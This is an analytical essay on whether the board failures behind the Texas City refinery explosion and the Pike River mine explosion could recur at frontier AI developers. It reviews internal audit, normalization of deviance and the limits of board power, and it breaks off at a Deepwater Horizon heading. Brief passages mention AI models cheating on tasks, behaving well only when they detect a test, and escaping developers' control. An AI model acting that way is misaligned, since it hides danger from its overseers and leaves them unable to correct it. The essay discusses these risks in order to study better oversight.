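# How far high-hazard industry board failures transfer to AI developers

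## How boards learn of danger, and the two kinds of company compared

A board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing a company and its chief executive. In high-hazard industries such as oil refining, mining, aviation and nuclear power, where a single failure can kill many people, that duty includes preventing disasters. Boards have sometimes failed at it badly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) cites earlier research on major accidents, which found that somebody in the organisation usually knew of the safety failures beforehand, but the people with the power to decide either had not heard of them or had not acted.

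Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have boards too, and many people who work on those models believe that a bad enough failure could also cost many lives. Whether directors would hear of the danger in time depends largely on how people inside the company pass on bad news. Investigators have documented this unusually fully at one oil refinery.

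### What a board can know

Directors usually meet a few times a year. Some are executives of the company, while the outside directors have their main work elsewhere. Together they appoint the chief executive, set broad goals and check results, and they leave managers to run the business. BP, the London-based oil company, worked this way in the early 2000s. Its board gave the chief executive authority over the business within a few written limits, and those on safety were very general. One required him to consider how the health, safety and environmental consequences of any action would affect long-term shareholder value. A committee of directors, the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee, monitored safety for the board.

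Nearly everything such a committee knows comes from the managers whose work it has to judge. Directors can visit a site, hire an auditor or call an engineer, but their reason for doing so would normally come from management too. At BP, each refinery sent an annual report to head office, where staff merged it with those of the other refineries. Managers then combined the result into a report on the whole refining and marketing division, and the committee received a summary for the entire company. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that the divisional report no longer showed any single refinery's performance. This kind of merging is a filter, meaning a feature of an organisation that stops, delays or weakens a warning on its way to the board.

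### Process safety and the injury rate

Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions, fires and toxic releases. It relies on many layers of protection, including relief valves, alarms, pipe inspections, start-up procedures and operators' experience. Personal or occupational safety deals with everyday accidents and injuries such as falls, strains and vehicle collisions. Its methods are simpler and include machine guards, protective equipment and training workers to notice the hazards in front of them. A company can be good at preventing injuries and bad at preventing explosions, and the Baker Panel concluded that this was roughly true of BP's American refineries.

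BP judged its safety mainly by its injury rate. The standard American formula multiplies the number of recordable injuries and illnesses by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked, which gives the number per 100 full-time employees per year. The Texas City refinery had about 1,800 BP employees, who worked some 3.6 million hours a year, so one injury added roughly 0.06 to the annual rate. A death added the same amount, while a cloud of flammable vapour that drifted off without igniting added nothing.

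The rate therefore carries almost no information about explosions until one happens. The panel quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who explains that explosions are normally too rare to show up in injury data, so the data measure how well a company handles its minor hazards. The data can also do harm, because managers attend to what they measure and a falling number gives them a reason to stop worrying.

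Companies understandably used the injury rate, since the US workplace regulator required employers to record injuries and there was no generally accepted equivalent for process safety. The panel thought other refiners probably relied on it too. But better measures were available, such as the number of leaks ("loss of containment") or overdue safety inspections. Neither always reveals a danger, since a valve can fail the day after it passes inspection. But both can get worse while the injury rate is still improving, as the number of leaks did at Texas City.

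### Texas City

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours and let none out. The level gauge measured only part of the bottom nine feet, and it showed the level falling while the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, the pressure opened relief valves, and the liquid rushed into a drum with a stack open to the air. It shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited. BP engineers had proposed in 2002 to connect the drum to a flare, which burns escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option.

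The explosion killed 15 contractors, all in or near office trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted another 180 people injured, while the Baker Panel counted more than 170. Officials told 43,000 residents to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called the explosion the worst American industrial accident since 1990.

People at the refinery had been expecting a serious accident. In 2002 a new site director, who thought the plant was "in complete decline", ordered a study of its condition. The study team counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and reported serious concern about a major accident. A second analysis that year attributed the plant's problems to a 41 per cent fall in maintenance spending during the 1990s. Leaks rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2004 a ruptured pipe caused a $30 million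 fire, a contractor fell to his death, and hot water and steam fatally burned two workers. Late that year consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, and told the refinery's managers that they had never met such intense worry about catastrophe among the people "closest to the valve". Workers complained that managers focused too much on seat belts. The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed a probable death at the site within 12 to 18 months as a key risk.

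Much of this reached senior people in the company. London executives saw the 2002 study. A presentation at a September 2004 meeting of BP's refining leaders classed Texas City as high risk. In October 2004 the head of refining and marketing, who reported directly to BP's group chief executive, met the site's managers and saw a presentation that included photographs of the dead. In February 2005 two refining vice presidents heard the consultants' main findings. So a failure to pass on warnings cannot be the whole explanation, at least up to two levels below the board.

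These executives had received warnings, but they had also seen a good injury rate. When the head of refining and marketing visited in July 2004, the site reported its "best ever" figure. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever. BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining stated that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving. The refinery's bonus scheme reinforced this tendency. Cost counted for 50 per cent and safety for 10, and the only safety measure for 2003–04 was the injury rate.

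It is harder to establish what the directors knew, and the two inquiries conflict. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the safety reports that went to BP's executives and board did not mention the three major accidents of 2004. Yet the Baker Panel, which read the committee's annual reports for 1999 to 2005, quotes a passage from the report covering 2003 in which managers cite the Texas City fire of early 2004 as a process safety failing. On that evidence, managers did report at least one of the three accidents to directors, as an example in a paragraph about the whole company.

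In the same reports, managers also warned the committee year after year that the integrity of BP's plants was a serious risk, and described new standards that would deal with it. In the report for 2002 they promised to track leaks and overdue inspections, but the later reports never included the figures. The report for 2003 instead gave a 16 per cent improvement in the frequency of injuries and a fall in major plant-integrity incidents from 63 to 37. The panel considered this a misreading, because year-to-year changes in such infrequent accidents show little.

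The panel did not establish whether anyone on the committee asked what had happened to the missing figures, because it never met the directors and saw only portions of the committee's minutes. Its charter also ruled out assigning blame, and it found only that the board had not ensured, "as a best practice", that management ran an effective process safety system. The Chemical Safety Board's investigators were blunter, finding oversight by BP's board ineffective and pointing out that no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety. That fits the rest of the record. BP's directors had heard that process safety was a problem, but they lacked the numbers that would have shown it getting worse at one refinery, and probably also the training to notice that the numbers were missing.

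### What a frontier AI developer is

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, makes software. Its main product is a model, a very large file of numbers called weights, which the company produces by running a training process on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. The model can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. These abilities come from training, not from code that staff write line by line, so staff find out what a model can do, and how it behaves, largely by testing it.

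The harms people fear most from AI are misuse, loss of control and theft. Misuse means somebody uses a model to attack computer systems or to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. Theft means a criminal group or a foreign government copies the weights, which gives it everything the model can do and lets it remove the safeguards. Experts disagree about how likely these harms are and how bad they could get.

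Specialists well down the organisation are the first to see evidence of such dangers. A researcher watching a training run may notice the model cheating on its tasks. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, may find that a model helps with something it should refuse. Security engineers see signs of an intrusion, and the staff who monitor customers' use see attempts at abuse. Their reports have to pass through team leaders, heads of research or safety, and the executives who decide on releases before reaching the chief executive and then the directors. This is true even at OpenAI, where a board committee can delay or halt a release.

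The directors of an AI developer are in much the same position as BP's, at the far end of a chain of managers. The instruments are also similar, though less closely. The operators at Texas City trusted a gauge that covered only the bottom few feet of a very tall tower, and an AI evaluation covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

A developer with one main line of models has no string of refineries whose safety results can be averaged together, so a warning about its newest model is probably more likely to reach the board than a warning about Texas City was. Google DeepMind is an exception because it is part of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and much else. But an AI board has less time to act. Texas City deteriorated over more than a decade, whereas a developer may train, test and release a model in the space of a few board meetings.

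### What it would mean for the failure to transfer

Are the boards of frontier AI developers exposed to the failure that BP's board suffered? In that failure, people inside the company know of a danger that could kill many people, but the directors do not know of it, or do not understand it, in time to act. How dangerous AI is and whether any director has broken the law are separate questions.

The cause, warning signs or remedy of a failure in one industry can also apply in another. At BP, one cause was that directors relied on summaries from managers whose pay depended partly on the injury rate. One warning sign was that the number of leaks rose by half in two years while managers celebrated their injury figures. Among other remedies, the Baker Panel recommended a set of process safety measures for the board to track and an independent monitor to report to the directors every year for at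 least five years.

The cause of a board failure can be present at an AI developer even if the warning sign and the remedy don't transfer. If the developer's directors depend on management's summaries, as BP's did, the cause is present. But there may be no count of anything in AI that experts accept as they accept a count of leaks. In that case the warning sign has no counterpart, and neither does any remedy that consists of showing the board the count. A remedy can also transfer without the cause. An independent monitor, for example, might do a great deal of good at an AI developer whose troubles look nothing like BP's.

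Safety officials borrow lessons across industries. The Chemical Safety Board modelled its Texas City investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Three months after the Baker Panel reported, the U.S. Department of Energy (2007), whose facilities include nuclear sites and research laboratories, circulated the panel's findings as an advisory because it considered safety culture and process safety management relevant to its own operations. Acting on a lesson is harder than borrowing it, as BP had already shown. In 2000 its complex at Grangemouth, Scotland, had three serious accidents within two weeks. British regulators criticised the company for judging its major hazards by injury figures, and BP agreed in writing that such figures could create a false sense of security. Five years later its managers in Texas were still relying on them. The lesson had not carried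 over between two sites of the same company, which had much more in common than refining and AI development do.

Four differences between the industries might weaken the comparison further. Refiners have decades of fires and explosions to study, while AI developers have had few serious accidents that could teach directors what a real warning looks like. Engineers broadly agree that a thinning pipe is dangerous, but AI researchers often disagree about what a worrying test result means. AI developers restrict access to their most sensitive work to prevent theft, and these restrictions can keep evidence from directors. Finally, an AI developer's founder or chief executive may hold so many votes, or seem so hard to replace, that even a fully informed board could not stop them.

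## Three views on whether the industrial lessons apply

Few people have asked whether a board failure like BP's could happen at an AI developer. The closest work is mostly about related subjects, such as liability law, safety culture, risk management or the troubles of OpenAI. It contains roughly three views. The organisational view is that the industrial lessons apply because the organisation failed, whatever the machinery did. The mismatch view is that the comparison misleads because AI is a different kind of hazard from a refinery or a mine. The power view is that the other two put too much weight on information, since a board that knows of a danger may still be unable to stop it.

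### The organisational view

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reviewed disasters including Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They concluded that people knew of the hazards, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They see the same preconditions across the information technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". They reject the idea that AI is too new for safety science to apply.

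One of their cases, Silicon Valley Bank, involves no dangerous machinery. The bank's risk staff ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and they responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in the run that followed. If a bank can fail to act on a warning much as a refinery does, the cause probably isn't specific to refineries.

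The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied *Challenger*, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people gradually accept a known departure from the rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers are prone to it for four reasons. Competition means that anyone who wants to delay a release has to prove it unsafe, when those who want to ship should have to prove it safe. Each release that passes without catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve. Division of labour and layers of management keep safety findings from the people who decide, even though nobody means to hide them. Developers also write, run and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did a good deal of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX.

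The evidence for this pattern is much weaker for AI than for the disasters. Barkett and colleagues rely largely on public resignations by safety researchers and on revisions to companies' safety policies, and they admit that both would also fit companies that are learning as they go. They have better support for their claim that the pattern isn't confined to one industry, citing Sedlar and colleagues' review of 33 studies, which found it in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

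Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, call nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. Their subject is legal liability, and they draw the parallel because one accident, such as a reactor meltdown or a takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended), could do more damage than any company could pay for. They also draw a lesson about organisations from Japan. According to research by Juraku and Sugawara, nuclear governance there before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance. Kierans and colleagues fear the same could happen at AI developers, which may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to help build the next ones. They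 want developers to document how they weighed each risk and why, because a record of compliance alone would not have exposed the problems in Japan.

Kroll and colleagues would not accept the comparison with a meltdown. They reject talk of AI as a disaster in itself, which they think draws attention away from the risks of particular systems in use. So people can share the organisational view while disagreeing completely about how dangerous AI is.

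Schuett (2023) has more to say about boards than anyone else in this camp. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he argues that executives may tell part-time directors only what the directors want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, since the people who manage the risk know far more about it than the board that oversees them. Most listed companies deal with this through the Three Lines Model. The teams that build the product manage its risks, specialist risk staff support and challenge them, and a separate internal audit team checks whether this works and reports to the board. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

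At an AI developer, auditors could ask why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others. They could sit in when researchers discuss a worrying result, since people who want to release a model have a reason to play it down. An engineer whose manager threatened to fire them for speaking up could go to the auditors instead. Schuett saw no public sign that the leading developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. OpenAI has since created a Safety and Security Committee of directors who can delay or halt a release. Schuett concedes that audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that it works only if auditors can spot bad practices. Other industries face the same problems, and he considers internal audit an obvious first step that may not be enough.

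Leo Strine (2025) makes a lawyer's version of the argument in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*. He is a former chief justice of Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. He lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline among the harmful products that companies have sold for profit. He thinks the novelty of AI tempts people to believe that safeguards that worked before cannot work now. The greater danger, in his view, is that people may decide to trust the developers.

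In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that he attributed some disasters to serious managerial failures instead, which suggests that good management can make a difference.

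Partly in reaction to Perrow, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to find out how people run dangerous technology for years without a major accident. They called such operators high-reliability organisations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists their usual traits, including redundancy, constant training through simulation, and a mixture of central and local control in which everyone shares the same priorities but people on the spot make the decisions. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that wherever the stakes are high, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. The traits of these organisations are mostly habits of operators and engineers. The habit that matters most to directors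 is probably investigating small irregularities instead of tolerating them, which Kroll and colleagues also describe, because a board will never hear about an irregularity that nobody investigates.

If the organisational view is right, an investigator who read a developer's internal messages after a serious failure should find that specialists had described the danger fairly clearly, and that the description had grown milder at identifiable steps on its way to the board. The failure would surprise the directors but not the specialists. Barkett and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a disaster. If deviance is becoming normal, successive versions of a company's safety policy should grow more permissive, and the changes should follow competitive events such as a rival's release. If the company is learning, the changes should follow new safety evidence.

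The organisational view would look much weaker if an auditor found little difference between what a developer's specialists believed and what its directors had heard, particularly if something then went badly wrong anyway.

### The mismatch view

It is hard to find anyone who holds the mismatch view without reservations. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) perhaps states it most clearly, though the article's purpose is nearly the opposite. It lists four traits that no other single field of risk management shares with AI.

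The risk changes fast, because a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier estimates obsolete. There is often an adversary, either a person misusing a model or an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes. The risks range from harmful images to biological weapons, and much of the harm would fall on society rather than the company. The article concludes that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for methods, though Kierans and colleagues find nuclear power the closest industry.

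Some of these differences are less striking when the comparison is with high-hazard industries. Refineries and reactors also endanger the public. The article's mining example, in which a machine malfunctions and an employee gets hurt, is an everyday injury, but mines also explode and collapse.

The points about speed and adversaries are harder to dismiss. Attackers deliberately look for weaknesses that inspectors missed, a problem that corrosion in a pipe doesn't pose. Schuett himself raises the possibility that a model may come to behave well only when it detects a test. The evidence that reaches directors would then be wrong even if everyone had passed it on faithfully. The level gauge at Texas City also misled the operators, but no deception was involved.

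For each difference, AI Frontiers recommends that AI developers copy a practice from another field. Finance gives every type of risk a single owner, and all the owners meet regularly as a committee. Cybersecurity has a framework called FAIR, which assesses the strength of the attacker separately from the strength of the defences. Environmental assessors combine many kinds of harm and many kinds of evidence. Enterprise risk management, which covers everything that might go wrong at a large company, uses internal and external audit. Schuett also recommends audit, but from nearly the opposite starting point.

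Opponents of the mismatch view have made the strongest argument for it. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers working on *Challenger* could inspect the rubber seals that eventually failed and measure how far they had eroded. The failures of AI systems are more diffuse, and often nobody can tell whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the model. Schuett adds that developers have little historical data, so they have to rely on forecasts, and that their risk assessment methods look much less sophisticated than those in nuclear power and aviation. Kierans and colleagues concede that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities and can be dangerous while still in development.

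Even a good measurement may be hard to interpret. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a model's score on a safety test often improves simply because the model has become more capable, and the added capability can keep the overall risk from falling. BP could at least have looked at its count of leaks instead of its injury rate. The *Overview* accepts that high-reliability organisations can avoid catastrophes, but says that AI developers will have to go beyond what those organisations do.

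Critics of the nuclear comparison have observed that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and discrete disasters, and that AI involves none of these. Kierans and colleagues agree, but reply that they are comparing AI with civilian power stations, not weapons. This answers the point about central control better than the point about physical limits, because reactors also have physical limits and engineers know roughly where they are.

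The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly disagree with the view that AI is exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, and that people and organisations will mostly stay in control of it. If organisations do stay in control, how they fail matters a good deal, so the essay gives the organisational view some indirect support. It does less to weaken the argument about speed, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from their application and adoption, which happen on different timescales. Society may well take decades to absorb AI while a board that approves releases has to keep up with a new model every few months.

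In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer Thompson, a commentator who believes that AI's unplanned abilities make it fundamentally unlike earlier technologies. His premise is close to the mismatch view, but he concludes that governments should restrict what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer to make society more resilient, and neither position settles which oil company practices an AI developer's directors should copy.

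There is some direct evidence that industrial methods can work on AI. Rismani and colleagues, whose research Kierans and colleagues summarise, applied two standard techniques from aviation and medical devices for working out how a system might fail. The techniques transferred reasonably well. They uncovered hazards in machine-learning systems, but were workable only with continuous monitoring after release to cope with change.

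On the mismatch view, warnings at an AI developer might reach the board without much trouble, but directors would struggle to interpret them. Experts would disagree about what a test result meant, and the latest model would already have made the board's list of risks out of date. A developer that faithfully copied BP's remedies, with a set of indicators and an independent monitor, would have about as many unwelcome surprises as one that didn't. The view would be hard to defend if serious failures turned out to follow warnings that most specialists had agreed on, or if a handful of indicators, tracked over several generations of models, reliably got worse before incidents.

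### The power view

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Board Agenda (2023) sets out Tallarita's conclusions. A company serious about a social purpose has to constrain both its investors and its executives. Even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive, and no one has yet designed a watertight one. Independence is not enough, because directors also need a reason to pursue the social goal. The best hope may be to make safety profitable. Companies should also choose directors who see the risks differently from the people building the technology, a quality Tallarita calls cognitive distance.

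Only the last of these lessons deals much with what a board understands, and it does not fit the industrial record well. Tallarita suspects that the board that dismissed Altman had too little distance because it included many AI experts. The Chemical Safety Board made nearly the opposite complaint about BP's directors, that none had the relevant expertise.

Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell explains why Tallarita expects the profit motive to win. Investors in OpenAI had no formal say over the company, but Microsoft could offer to hire Altman and his key staff, in effect acquiring OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Any developer whose rules constrain it is vulnerable in this way, because its staff can take their knowledge somewhere with looser rules. Even perfect rules would not solve the problem, since investors want profits and would put their money into a rival with vaguer rules.

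Tallarita's warning goes further. Corporate governance handles unforeseen events by giving someone the right to decide what to do when they occur. That right is worthless if the event is an AI that nobody can switch off. He therefore thinks that good governance can help only for a transitional period and that governments will have to take over.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, identifies employees and technology partners as a different source of pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic took care to protect their boards from shareholders, but they gave large stakes in future profits to these two groups, which they can't easily do without.

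Power over appointments can affect what information reaches a board. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how a warning would move through OpenAI as it was structured that year. A team that tested models for dangerous abilities reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The board could overrule the leaders. But the chief executive appointed the group's members, in consultation with the board, and nothing protected them from removal. If the testers saw a risk and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors were supposed to check the chief executive, but they relied for information on people he had chosen.

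Caputo models his remedy on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve long terms and whose funding does not depend on the president's goodwill. He would have the board ratify appointments to the safety groups, protect their members from removal, and pay for their work from a separate fund. He admits that even this might not be enough. His account also exposes a weakness in the case for internal audit, because auditors whose careers depended on the chief executive would also filter what the board hears.

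People who reject the power view can find some support in the law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) stresses that the board, not the chief executive, is legally responsible for how a company conducts its business. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety committee has kept its existing authority, and that its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions. The law professors Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require a safety committee at every AI startup.

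Others think the directors have too much power. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard Law School, object that unelected directors at OpenAI and Anthropic can override investors. Their complaint concerns the directors' formal authority, while Tallarita's argument is about how effective that authority is when staff and investors refuse to go along with it, so both could be right.

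The OpenAI affair also fits views other than the power view. The directors who dismissed Altman gave as a reason that they did not trust him to share safety information candidly, according to an earlier article in Lawfare. Schuett uses the same episode to show what can happen when a board and its executives don't have the same information, but adds that internal audit might not have changed the outcome.

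If the power view is right, an investigator reading a developer's files would find a plainly worded warning in the board papers, and minutes showing that directors understood it. The release would have gone ahead anyway, or the board would have stopped it and then given way. A board might also never test its powers, which would be difficult to detect from outside because directors who have given up object no more than directors who agree. The best evidence against the view would be a case where a board delayed a valuable release against the chief executive's wishes, the directors kept their seats, and the company kept most of its staff. Records showing that directors were ready to act but had received no warning would also count against it.

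### Where the views part

The three views differ less on remedies than on causes. Supporters of both the organisational and the mismatch view recommend internal audit. Strine, Barkett and colleagues, Tallarita and Caputo all want outside regulation or oversight as well as better boards.

The organisational and mismatch views differ mainly on what specialists know before a failure. If a BP director had asked why a rising number of leaks at Texas City was bad, engineers there could have explained it. Anyone who expects AI developers to repeat BP's failure has to believe that the developers' evaluators and researchers will also have knowledge clear enough to pass on. If those specialists disagree with each other, even a perfect reporting system would only pass their disagreement on to the board.

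Barkett and colleagues also differ from the mismatch view on why a record without disasters is a problem. They argue that managers come to treat a run of uneventful releases as proof of safety. On the mismatch view, the problem is that nobody has yet had the accidents that would show which measurements to watch. Removing complacency would help with the first problem but do almost nothing for the second.

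The three views also differ on secrecy. On the organisational view, the limits that developers place on access to sensitive work are another filter, dangerous because they seem so reasonable. People who give more weight to the threat from adversaries are more likely to see these limits as a necessary drawback. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a practical problem and considers which ways of staffing an audit would keep the auditors independent without weakening information security.

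The power view and the organisational view differ on whether better information would change what a board does. Texas City is evidence for both views, since the directors lacked the figures but the executives below them had ample warning. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, come closest to holding both. They argue that part-time directors need an independent ally inside the company, but that the ally will reduce the risk only if the directors take it seriously and have the means to act.

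## How warnings were lost on the way to industrial boards

For *Man-made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents in Britain. He found that large accidents usually follow what he called an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a danger accumulate and nobody connects them. The information is split among several people, buried in one person's paperwork, or dismissed because it came from outsiders.

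This explains how a warning can exist within a company without anyone there fully taking it in. Turner was not mainly interested in boards, but inquiries into two 2010 disasters examined them closely. The disasters were an explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and the blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Together, the inquiries show at least six filters between the people who see a danger and the directors.

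### Six filters

The most familiar filter is a measure that tracks the wrong danger, as the injury rate did at Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes two refineries that won a national safety award that depended on injury records. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won it in 2010, a few weeks before an explosion there killed seven workers. CITGO's refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, won it for a year in which it had a major fire and released hydrofluoric acid. Everyday injuries can become what Turner called a decoy, a problem that people can see and deal with while a worse one grows.

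Reports also become less alarming as they move up the hierarchy, even when nobody lies. Each manager shortens the report from below, usually cutting places, dates and numbers first. Managers also add what they are doing about the problem, which makes it look solved. After three or four rounds of this, a foreman's complaint that the fans cannot clear the gas might reach the board as a line about continuing improvements to ventilation.

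Specialist knowledge can stay split between units. Diane Vaughan, in her study of the *Challenger* launch decision, called this structural secrecy. Each unit knows its own part of the work, but people elsewhere lack the training or time to see what its findings mean for them. Sending more documents doesn't solve this and can make it worse, because the important page is harder to find. The problem grows when the units belong to different companies.

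Normalization of deviance, also Vaughan's term, acts before the other filters. When an alarm has gone off ten times and nothing has happened, people come to see it as routine and stop reporting it, so no warning reaches those who might have softened or misread it.

A lack of bad news should reassure a board only if the directors have some other reason to think that bad news would reach them, because a board also hears nothing when the reporting system has broken down. Some directors treat silence as good news anyway. Shareholders who sued Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes alleged that the board had no proper system for hearing about aircraft safety. Silence can also benefit executives, who are harder to blame for ignoring a problem if they avoided receiving reports about it.

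Finally, production pressure discourages managers from reporting bad news. A manager who reports that a safety system isn't ready is also reporting that production will be late, so managers are tempted to wait for better evidence or try to fix the problem quietly first. Directors feel this pressure too, because a board that badly needs revenue has reason not to ask about safety problems.

### Pike River

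On 19 November 2010 methane exploded in the Pike River mine, on the West Coast of New Zealand's South Island. Two men got out and 29 died. Methane seeps from coal and can explode when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air, so a mine must drain it, dilute it with fans and measure it constantly. According to the overview volume of the *Commission's Report*, a roof fall in a worked-out area may have pushed a large amount of methane into the tunnels. The investigators could not establish what ignited it.

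The owner, Pike River Coal, had only this mine and had not finished building it. Production was years behind schedule, and the company needed more money. *What happened at Pike River* (2012), by the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, reports that the mine had six managers in the two years before the explosion. The company's health and safety manager estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the workers were in their first underground mine. The company was also starting hydro mining, which cuts coal with a jet of water and releases a lot of methane. In July 2010 it offered workers a bonus for starting it, and it deducted $200 for every shift a worker missed, even through illness.

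John Dow, the chairman, had spent his career in metal mining, and apparently none of the directors had worked in the local underground coal industry. The board met every month and received a report from the mine, but its safety figures were mainly injury rates and time lost through accidents. Nothing in the board's papers seems to have shown whether the ventilation and gas monitoring worked, though Dow thought the board was getting good information.

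Workers underground had been reporting the danger for months. According to the Royal Commission, they made 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lesser amounts in the 48 days before the explosion. RNZ (2012), New Zealand's public broadcaster, adds that the reports continued until the morning of the explosion and that nobody acted on them. In June a deputy, one of the officials who supervise miners underground, reported that air was recirculating dangerously. He blamed poor ventilation, leadership, engineering and maintenance, among other things. Pike had no proper system for bringing such reports together, so even its executives did not get an analysis that might have shown them the pattern.

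Two outside reviews also found serious problems. The first began in August 2009, when a professional colleague told Dow of concerns about the mine, including its training and culture. Dow discussed them with David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant, who suggested an audit of whether the mine complied with the law. Dow referred him to Peter Whittall, the general manager. Stewart visited eight times between February and April 2010 and found serious faults in systems that the miners' lives depended on. Dow later asked Stewart how it had gone but never asked for the reports. Pike's health and safety manager did not see them either.

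The other review came from Hawcroft, a firm that surveys risks for insurers. In July 2010 it rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its 2009 advice that Pike needed a broad assessment of its main hazards. The directors knew about the survey, but Dow had not read it and nobody briefed the board on it.

The board's health, safety and environment committee consisted of Dow and one other director. Its charter made it responsible for reviewing significant incidents and how management handled risk. It was supposed to meet twice a year, but when the mine exploded it had not met for 13 months and had no meetings planned for 2011. Dow said this was because the whole board was taking more interest in safety. The committee had recommended outside audits of the safety systems, then accepted management's view that the audits should wait until the systems had settled down.

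Dow told the Royal Commission that the site managers were very competent and had plenty of chances to raise concerns with him, for example at company dinners or barbecues. He compared the division between governing and managing a company to the separation of church and state. The commission rejected the comparison and summed up his attitude as assuming that "things were under control, unless told otherwise".

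The Pike chairman's evidence was not entirely consistent. The commission records that he was comfortable with the reporting, even after seeing how many serious incidents had never reached the board. But Barrett reports in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* that he conceded the system had failed and that he had not known how often methane exceeded 5 per cent.

The directors eventually questioned a new general manager about the safety systems when he attended his first board meeting on 15 November, four days before the explosion. According to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, they heard that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. By then the mine had weeks of reports of explosive gas, but the board received only this reassurance.

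Pike River suggests that distance alone doesn't explain why boards missed warnings. BP's directors were a long way from Texas City, and head office had merged the refinery's results with those of many other sites. Pike had 174 employees and one mine, and its directors sometimes met there. A short chain of managers may help, but Pike's directors still missed the warnings because they relied on managers to decide which ones to pass on.

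### Deepwater Horizon

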